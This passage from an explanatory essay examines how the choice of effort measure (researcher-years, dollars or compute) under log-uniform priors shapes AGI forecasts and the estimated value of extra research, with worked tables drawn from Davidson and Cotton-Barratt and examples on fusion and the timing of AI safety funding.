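Even imperfect comparisons limit what a forecaster can reasonably believe. If dozens of problems had taken between 20 and 200 years under a wide range of growth rates, a forecast of 10,000 years would need a special reason. Researchers could also use past problems to choose the measure, by comparing problems from fast-growing and slow-growing fields to see whether years or researcher-years gave the more consistent pattern.

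Davidson considered looking up how many researcher-years ambitious projects usually need, but instead adjusted the calendar forecast for growth. A good collection of such figures would be more useful than another argument about ignorance. It would need to include failed projects, since a list of successes omits the effort spent on problems that nobody solved.

### Translate one belief instead of choosing

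The last argument is that no measure deserves special treatment. A consistent person gives the same probability to a solution within ten years whichever measure is used to ask the question, and converts that belief between measures as in the cube factory example.

A forecaster who uses both measures without translating between them can lose money. Suppose the forecaster accepts the 10% from researcher-years and the 99% from compute. Based on the 10%, the forecaster should be willing to accept $15 for a ticket that pays $100 if the problem is solved within ten years. Based on the 99%, they should be willing to buy the ticket back for $95. After both trades the forecaster has lost $80, whether or not anyone solves the problem.

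Consistency therefore rules out using four orders of magnitude in every measure, but it doesn't determine which forecast to keep. A person could consistently keep the 10% forecast and translate it into compute, or keep the 99% forecast and translate it into researcher-years.

Forecasters turned to a log-uniform prior because they had no considered range to translate. Someone with a well-founded probability for each future date could just report it. Telling everyone else to translate their belief assumes they already have the belief they wanted the prior to supply.

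Translating a prior from one effort measure to another can still expose an implausible belief, such as the 2.6-fold range in researcher-years implied by a range of four orders of magnitude in compute.

Suppose the world's yearly use of compute stopped growing today, while researcher-years kept growing 10% a year. The table compares the chances of a solution within ten years under each measure, still assuming that four orders of magnitude remain in each.

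| Effort measure | If compute keeps growing | If yearly compute stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years | 10% | 10% |
| Equal-weight product of both | 55% | 18% |
| Compute | 99% | 25% |

A forecaster may have no view about how many orders of magnitude of effort remain but a clear view about how much a freeze on compute would matter. If mathematicians expect to settle a conjecture with pen and paper, a freeze should make little difference, which favours measuring effort in researcher-years. If the only known approach is a huge computer search, a freeze should greatly reduce the chance of a solution, which favours measuring effort in compute. For AGI, people disagree about how much a freeze would matter, and many are unsure.

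## Spreading belief over several measures

A forecaster who can't decide which measure to use can give each one some weight. Two of the worked examples assume that four orders of magnitude of effort remain, measured in researcher-years in one and in compute in the other. The first gives a 10% chance of a solution within ten years and the second gives 99%, so weighting them equally gives a forecast of 55%.

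An equal-weight product of researcher-years and compute also gave 55%, but using that measure meant assuming both inputs matter. Here the forecaster thinks one of the two beliefs is right but doesn't know which. The failure so far is evidence about which is right, because it was more likely under one belief than the other.

### Why failure changes the weights

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy explains the point with the example of a red button. Alex thinks two hypotheses are equally likely, that each press has a 50% chance of making a sound and that the button can never make one. Alex should therefore think there is a 50% chance that the button will never make a sound.

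Suppose Alex never changes these weights. Each press then has a 25% chance of making a sound, so the chance that the first three presses are all silent is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. But this chance must be at least 50%, because Alex gives a 50% chance to the button being permanently silent, in which case the first three presses are silent too.

The mistake is to ignore the evidence from each silent press. Alex's belief that the button works should fall from 1/2 to 1/3 after one silent press and to 1/5 after two. If the earlier presses were silent, the chance of a sound is 25% on the first press, 17% on the second and 10% on the third. The chance of silence on all three is 56%.

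Fixed weights cause the same trouble in the example with researcher-years and compute. Averaging the two ten-year chances gives 55%. Averaging the two beliefs' chances for each year and then combining the years gives 82%. The second figure is higher because the yearly chance under the compute belief rises to 95% by the tenth year, and that belief still has half the weight after nine years without a solution. If the weights are updated after each failed year, the two methods agree.

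### Updating between log-uniform beliefs

To update the weights, the forecaster multiplies each one by the probability of failure so far under the corresponding belief, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For a log-uniform prior, that probability is the share of the range that remains on a log scale, ln(y/z)/ln(y/x).

Suppose researcher-years have covered 3 of 7 orders of magnitude and compute has covered 20 of 24, and the two beliefs had equal weight before work began. Four orders remain in each, but the chance of failure so far was 4/7, or 57%, under the researcher-year belief and only 4/24, or 17%, under the compute belief. Updating on that failure shifts the weights to 77% for researcher-years and 23% for compute, which lowers the ten-year chance from 55% to about 30%.

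The lower limit, x, now affects the forecast. It cancels out when there is only one log-uniform prior, but not when there are two, because it determines how much probability each gave to the problem being solved within the effort already spent. The next table keeps the researcher belief unchanged and raises the lower limit for compute.

| Compute covered so far | Updated weight on compute | Chance within ten years |
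|---|---|---|
| 20 of 24 orders | 23% | 30% |
| 10 of 14 orders | 33% | 40% |
| 2 of 6 orders | 54% | 58% |

In the last row, failure raises the weight on compute because failure had a 67% chance under the compute belief and only a 57% chance under the researcher belief. Two forecasters who agree about everything that lies ahead can therefore disagree by a factor of two if they start counting compute at different points.

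Further failure keeps moving the weights. The next table continues the original example, with compute growing 2.5-fold a year and researcher-years 10%.

| Further years of failure | Weight on compute | Chance in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 13% | 3.6% |
| 9 | 3% | 4.2% |
| 11 | 0% | 1.2% |

After about ten years, compute reaches the upper limit of the compute belief, and only the researcher belief is left. The yearly chance of a solution then falls sharply even though both measures keep growing steadily, whereas with a single log-uniform prior over compute it did so only if growth almost stopped. The fall is sudden only because the compute belief has a hard upper limit. A belief with a tail would lose its weight more gradually.

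Davidson describes a similar pattern for rules based on trials. After a very long run of failures, a mixture of rules behaves like the one with the fewest virtual successes, which has the thickest tail. In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy report, he compares this to the result in economics that someone unsure of the right discount rate should discount the distant future at the lowest rate they think possible.

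### Davidson's tests

Davidson tested how much updating the weights matters by pairing the calendar-year rule, which gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036, with each of several other rules. He gave each rule in a pair a starting weight of 50%, then updated the weights on the absence of AGI by 2020. The compute rules use the high-spending path, and X is again the number of doublings of compute that equal one doubling of research.

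| Second rule | Counting starts | Forecast, fixed weights | Forecast, updated weights | Second rule's updated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years, growing 11% a year | 1956 | 6.1% | 5.9% | 44% |
| Researcher-years, growing 21% a year | 1956 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 38% |
| Researcher-years, growing 21% a year | 2000 | 9.9% | 9.7% | 48% |
| Compute, X = 5 | 1956 | 8.4% | 7.8% | 43% |
| Compute, X = 1 | 1956 | 13% | 8.3% | 23% |
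| Compute, even chance by 10^24 FLOP | 1956 | 10% | 8.6% | 38% |
| Compute, even chance by 10^41 FLOP | At 10^21 FLOP | 13% | 14% | 55% |

The compute rule with X = 1 and the one based on evolution's 10^41 FLOP each give a 22% chance of AGI by 2036 on their own. With fixed weights, the pairs that include these rules both give 13%. After the weights are updated, the pair with the X = 1 rule gives 8.3% and the pair with the evolution rule gives 14%.

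The start date explains the difference. The rule with X at 1 counts every increase in compute since 1956, nearly 18 orders of magnitude, and by Davidson's formula it gave about a 76% chance of AGI by 2020. The calendar rule gave only 18%, so the absence of AGI by 2020 counts heavily against the rule with X at 1. It counts little against the evolution rule, which includes only the last 2.5 orders of magnitude and gave about an 11% chance.

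(The 55% in the last row looks slightly too high. A rule would reach that weight only if it had given AGI no chance at all by 2020, and counting the 2.5 orders of failure gives 52%. The forecast would still be above 13%.)

When a rule is based on trials, a late start raises the overall forecast in two ways. The rule is updated on fewer failures, so its own forecast stays high, and it also keeps more of its weight. With a log-uniform prior, a late start raises the overall forecast only because the prior keeps more of its weight.

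Updating lowers every forecast in these tests except the last, but never below 5%. Where it lowers the forecast, weight moves to the calendar rule, and an average can't be lower than the lowest forecast in it. The record of failure in these pairs therefore can't bring the forecast down to around 1%. A forecast that low requires a rule that gave a low probability from the start.

The same tests help explain why, according to Epoch AI, this extension doesn't change Davidson's final numbers much. His central forecast starts with 30% on each of the three measures and 10% on AGI being impossible. Half of the compute weight goes to the evolution rule, which starts late. By his formulas, the total weight on compute falls only from 30% to 28%, and updating lowers the forecast from about 7.6% to 7.3%. In his low-end forecast, failure by 2020 had at least a 90% chance under every rule, so the weights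 hardly change.

The 10% weight on impossibility also rises after failure, because failure was certain under that hypothesis. The size of the rise depends on which other hypotheses share the weight. When Davidson put 20% on impossibility and the rest on compute with X at 1, the weight on impossibility rose to 50% by 2020, and the forecast fell from 22% to 11%. With the rest on the evolution rule instead, the weight on impossibility rose only to 22%, and the forecast fell from 22% to 17%.

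Giving some weight to impossibility can make a more optimistic rule produce a lower forecast. With 20% on impossibility and the rest on calendar years, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives a 6.3% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/10 gives 5.9%. The second rule puts so much probability on early success that the lack of success so far leaves most of the weight on impossibility.

### Are the weights any less arbitrary?

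The main objection to weighting is that it replaces one arbitrary choice with several. The forecaster no longer has to pick a single measure but must pick initial weights and lower limits, and there may be no better evidence for those. Davidson says he set his weights by intuition. His low-end forecast gives compute no weight, and his high-end forecast gives it 40%.

If the forecaster in the worked example had started with 20% on compute instead of 50%, the updated ten-year chance would be 16%. Starting with 80% would make it 58%.

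The lower limits may be harder to defend than the weights. In a comment on Epoch AI's explainer, a reader denied that AI research had any clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. If the reader is right, nobody can say how many trials have failed, and the update depends on that number.

One reply is that using a single measure is also a choice of weights, and the most extreme one. It puts 100% on one belief and nothing on the others, and no amount of failure can change those weights. If the initial weight on compute varies between 20% and 80%, the ten-year chance varies between 16% and 58%. That range is wide, but much narrower than the 10% to 99% from choosing one measure or the other.

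A forecaster can also test a lower limit by checking what it implies about the past. In the worked example, the compute belief gave an 83% chance that people would have solved the problem by now. A forecaster who thinks no sensible person would have expected a solution by now should raise the lower limit or give the belief less initial weight. This still takes judgement, but it is easier to judge how surprising it is that the problem is unsolved than to judge how much compute first made a solution possible.

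Small errors in the lower limit barely change the forecast when effort has already covered many orders of magnitude. If compute had covered 18 of 22 orders instead of 20 of 24, the ten-year chance would be 32% instead of 30%. Davidson found in his Open Philanthropy report that starting the compute count at $10 or $100 of spending, instead of $1, adds only about one or two percentage points to the exchange-rate forecast. The large differences come from moving the lower limit by many orders of magnitude, as the evolution rule does.

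A forecaster who favours compute, and knows that the problem is still unsolved, can misuse that freedom to protect the belief by declaring that all the failures came too early to count. Davidson warns that initial weights must not take the failure into account, because the update would then count it twice. The start date should also be chosen without regard to the failures. Davidson starts at 10^21 FLOP based on the compute needed to debug a brain-sized program. Someone could have given that reason before any attempt had failed, although it depends on a disputed estimate of the brain's computation.

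Averaging also hides how much the forecasts differ. A forecaster who reports only the 30% leaves out that it combines forecasts of 10% and 99%, and that good evidence about which measure matters could move it most of the way to either one. Publishing the separate forecasts and their weights lets readers substitute their own.

Time reduces some of the disagreement. Two forecasters who began with 20% and 80% of their belief on compute now give ten-year chances of 16% and 58%. If the problem is still unsolved in 11 years and growth has continued as expected, compute will have passed its upper limit, and both will give a 1.2% chance for the following year.

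## What the choice of measure does to the value of extra work

A funder deciding whether to pay for more research needs to know what the extra work would change, and a forecast doesn't show that. Switching the effort measure from researcher-years to compute can raise a ten-year forecast from 10% to 99% without changing the estimated value of extra work. In other cases, it can cut that value by 90% without changing the forecast.

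### How much sooner the solution comes

Suppose a solution brings a benefit B every year from the day it arrives. Extra work today is then valuable because it brings that day closer. Cotton-Barratt estimates this value by working out how much time one extra unit of effort saves.

Let R be the effort people now put in each year. If the solution would have come t years from now, people will by then be supplying Re^(gt) units a year. The extra unit lets them finish one unit earlier, which saves 1/(Re^(gt)) years. In the worked example, about 95 people are working on the problem, so an extra researcher-year saves 3.8 days if the solution is imminent. If the solution is 50 years away, about 11,000 people will be working on it when it arrives, and the same researcher-year saves only 47 minutes.

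Under steady growth, the yearly chance of a solution is pg/ln(y/z), where p is the probability of success before the limit. Multiplying this chance by the time saved and the yearly benefit, then adding up over all the years until the limit, gives:

∫ [pg / ln(y/z)] × [B / (Re^(gt))] dt = pB / (R ln(y/z)) × (1 − z/y)

The last factor is 0.99 when two orders of magnitude remain and 0.9999 when four do, so it can be dropped. The value of one extra unit is:

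pB / (R ln(y/z))

The growth rate has cancelled. Faster growth makes an early solution likelier, but it also means that more people will be working when the solution comes, so each added unit advances the date by less. In the worked example, where p is 1, an extra researcher-year brings the solution forward by an average of ten hours, whether effort grows 10% a year or 50%. (Cotton-Barratt works in whole years, where the growth rate cancels only approximately, and only if it is small.)

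The formula resembles a rule of thumb that the charity evaluator GiveWell and 80,000 Hours have used to compare causes. The rule considers a problem's size, neglectedness and tractability, which correspond here to B, 1/R and p/ln(y/z).

### The return on fusion research

Cotton-Barratt applies the formula to fusion, with $5 billion of effort a year, a yearly benefit of $1,000 billion, and a 50% chance of success by the time total effort reaches 100 times its present level. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the return on an extra dollar is:

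(0.5 × $1,000 billion) / ($5 billion × 4.6) = $22

*Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* starts from yearly spending of $1.5 billion, found in a quick search, and raises it to $5 billion to allow for contributions other than money. Its figure for the benefit, a little over 1% of the world economy, is a guess.

Funding alone has since averaged about €5.1 billion a year. Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026) counts €20.35 billion of public funding and private capital in China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US between 2022 and 2025, though recipients may not have spent it all yet. Scaling up the annual figure by the same proportion as the post did would give about €17 billion. If we treat euros and dollars as equal and keep the other inputs, the return would then be about $6 per dollar.

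The estimate assumes that other funders don't react to the extra money, that the solution arrives all at once, and that difficulty is log-uniform up to the limit. It also assumes that effort grows at a constant rate, and that each year with the solution has the same present value, no matter when that year falls or how long people have had the solution. Cotton-Barratt expects most of these assumptions to introduce errors of no more than a factor of two or three.

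Growth in effort can matter even more. If yearly effort on fusion stayed constant, an extra dollar would save the same amount of time whenever the solution came, and the return would be pB/R, or $100. But if past effort grew 10% a year, constant effort would take more than 1,000 years to reach the limit, so the $100 return depends on valuing fusion in the year 3000 as highly as fusion today.

Actual growth is uneven. Private fusion companies raised 70% more in the year to July 2026 than in the year before, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). Four companies raised about half of the $4.48 billion total reported in World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026), so a few large deals can greatly change the yearly figure. The formula gives $22 whether growth is 10% or 70%, but only if that growth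 continues until effort reaches the limit. That would take 48 years at 10% and less than nine at 70%.

Guesses about the inputs can cause larger errors than the formula does. In the comments on the post on Fermi estimates, one participant estimated that $1 billion a year goes into work on anti-ageing medicine and that success would add 250 million years of healthy life annually. They put the chance of success at 20% by the time total effort reaches 300 times the effort so far. Those figures imply a cost of about $114 per healthy year gained. Their previous estimate was a couple of orders of magnitude more favourable.

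### The same forecast with different values

Suppose a funder adds 1% of a year's present effort. The next table shows how much sooner the solution comes, on average, under each measure. In the middle columns, the forecaster assumes that four orders of magnitude remain in every measure. In the last two columns, the forecaster assumes that four orders of magnitude remain in researcher-years and converts this to 11 in dollars and 38 in compute.

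| Effort measure | Ten-year chance, four orders in each | Time saved | Ten-year chance, one belief translated | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years | 10% | 9.5 hours | 10% | 9.5 hours |
| Dollars | 28% | 9.5 hours | 10% | 3.5 hours |
| Compute | 99% | 9.5 hours | 10% | 1.0 hours |

The forecast depends on g/ln(y/z), while the time saved depends only on ln(y/z). Translating the belief widens the range for compute 9.6-fold, which reduces the time saved by the same factor.

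The translated beliefs give the same forecast but imply different effects if a funder adds only researchers or only compute. After 20 years of growth, 1% of this year's research would equal 0.15% of the research done that year, but 1% of this year's compute would equal about a ten-billionth of the compute used that year. Someone who thinks compute drives progress should therefore expect extra compute today to make little difference to a solution that is far off.

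Even when every measure gives 9.5 hours, the funder has to know what the problem depends on before deciding what to buy. The figure for compute applies only if the problem depends on compute. If it depends on researchers instead, buying more compute saves no time.

### Doing planned work a year earlier

The growth rate doesn't cancel for a funder who pays for all the work on a problem. Cotton-Barratt compares spending a dollar on research now with investing it for a year and spending it then. Total effort by the end of next year is the same either way, so the only gain from acting now is a higher chance of having the solution a year earlier. That gain is worth pB/(z ln(y/z)) per dollar, and the funder should keep spending until this value falls to the interest rate.

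This formula uses the total effort so far, z, in place of the yearly effort, R, in the earlier one. Under steady growth z is R/g, so the value of doing a year's work one year earlier is B times the yearly chance of a solution. If four orders of magnitude remain in each measure, doing 1% of a year's work one year earlier brings the solution forward by an average of 54 minutes when effort is measured in researcher-years, 2.5 hours when it is measured in dollars and 8.7 hours when it is measured in compute.

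If the interest rate is 3% and there is a 50% chance of success by the time total effort reaches a thousand times its current level, the funder should already have spent about twice the yearly benefit. Few research problems have only one funder, but the calculation also applies to a society deciding how much to spend on a problem in total.

### When the solution has a deadline

Some solutions bring no lasting benefits. Cotton-Barratt's example is breaking a cypher to read a single message, using techniques that will never be useful again. If the message matters only for the next T years, extra work is valuable only if it raises the chance of breaking the cypher within that time.

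By the deadline, total effort will have reached ze^(gT). If p is 1, adding one unit to that total raises the chance of success in time by approximately:

1 / (ze^(gT) ln(y/z))

The gain is zero if effort will reach the upper limit before the deadline anyway. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applies the same principle to AI safety research, which has to succeed before people build the AI it is meant for. The extra chance of success from extra work is inversely proportional to the total effort by the deadline. In the paper, effort can be measured in dollars or researcher-years, but the paper doesn't compare measures. The comparison below is a new calculation from the formulas, not a published result.

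The table shows how much one extra year's worth of present effort adds to the chance of meeting the deadline, with four orders of magnitude remaining in each measure.

| Years until the deadline | Researcher-years | Dollars | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 1.2% | 0.62% |
| 5 | 0.62% | 0.74% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.39% | 0.20% | 0.001% |

With a ten-year deadline, extra work today is worth least under the measure that gives the highest chance of a solution. Doubling this year's research raises a 10% chance by 0.4 percentage points, while doubling this year's compute raises a 99% chance by 0.001 percentage points.

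An extra year's worth of compute today adds little mainly because compute grows about 9,500-fold in ten years. Almost all the compute that people use before the deadline therefore comes near the end, and today's contribution hardly changes the total. The near-certainty of success matters less. If ten orders of magnitude of compute remained, the chance of success within ten years would be only 40%, but the gain from the extra year's worth would be even smaller, at 0.0004 percentage points.

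The order reverses for short deadlines, because a year's worth of compute is a large addition to a total that has had little time to grow. Measuring effort in compute gives the largest gain if the deadline is less than 1.9 years away, in dollars if it is between 1.9 and 6.1 years away, and in researcher-years if it is later.

This reversal also explains why the growth rate cancelled earlier. When a solution brings benefits every year, extra work raises the chance of having the solution by each future year, so the value of the work is the sum of the gains over all possible deadlines. Measuring effort in compute rather than researcher-years makes the gains larger for early deadlines and smaller for late ones, but the two sums are almost equal.

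### If early work attracts more work

The deadline formula adds today's work to a future total that is otherwise fixed. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes an informal version of this reasoning, in which most useful AI safety work will happen at "crunch time" and work done now adds little. That conclusion is wrong if early work increases the amount of later work.

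Cotton-Barratt models the opposite extreme, where raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher from then on. The gain is then the same for every deadline, as long as effort stays below the upper limit. For a deadline five years away, an extra year's worth of present effort adds 1.0 percentage points when effort is measured in researcher-years, 2.5 in dollars and 7.1 in compute, which had the smallest gain at the other extreme.

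The choice between these assumptions also changed Cotton-Barratt's conclusions. He compared safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. In his colleagues' median estimates, the early scenario was about a fifth as likely as the later one, but the later one would receive ten times as much work in total. If early work attracts no further work, an extra unit aimed at the early scenario is about three times as valuable as one aimed at the later scenario. If early work keeps the total proportionally higher, a unit aimed at the later scenario is about 1.5 times as valuable as one aimed at the early scenario.

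Which assumption is better depends on the kind of work. Ord suggests that an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of labour later, but that specific research done too early could be less than a tenth as valuable as it would be later, because researchers can't yet see what they will need. Extra computing time that leaves no useful result and attracts no new funding fits the additive model better.

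Forecasts of other people's effort are also a weak point in more detailed models. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) calculates how fast a funder should spend before AGI arrives at an unknown date, and recommends between 5% and 35% of capital a year in most cases. It lists as a critical limitation that it models research by outsiders poorly, which matters especially for people who expect AGI to take a long time. In the deadline formula, the gain in researcher-years differs from the gain in compute because that outside research grows.

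AI labour could also make early human work lose importance faster. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* reports that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown 10% to 25% a year. It adds that hiring AI workers may be far easier to scale up than hiring people. If AI does most of the research before the deadline, a human researcher-year today would be a much smaller share of the total than 10% growth implies.

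### If nobody knows the deadline

Calculating the gain from extra work at a single date exaggerates the differences between measures. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI powerful enough to transform the world, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Someone that uncertain should average the gains over the possible dates, because that average can be very different from the gain at the average date.

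Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be 3 or 17 years away, which keeps the average at ten years. An extra year's worth of present effort then adds 0.48 percentage points if effort is measured in researcher-years, 0.63 if it is measured in dollars and 0.31 if it is measured in compute. The gain under the compute measure is about 300 times as large as with a deadline exactly ten years away, and all of it comes from the possibility of a three-year deadline.
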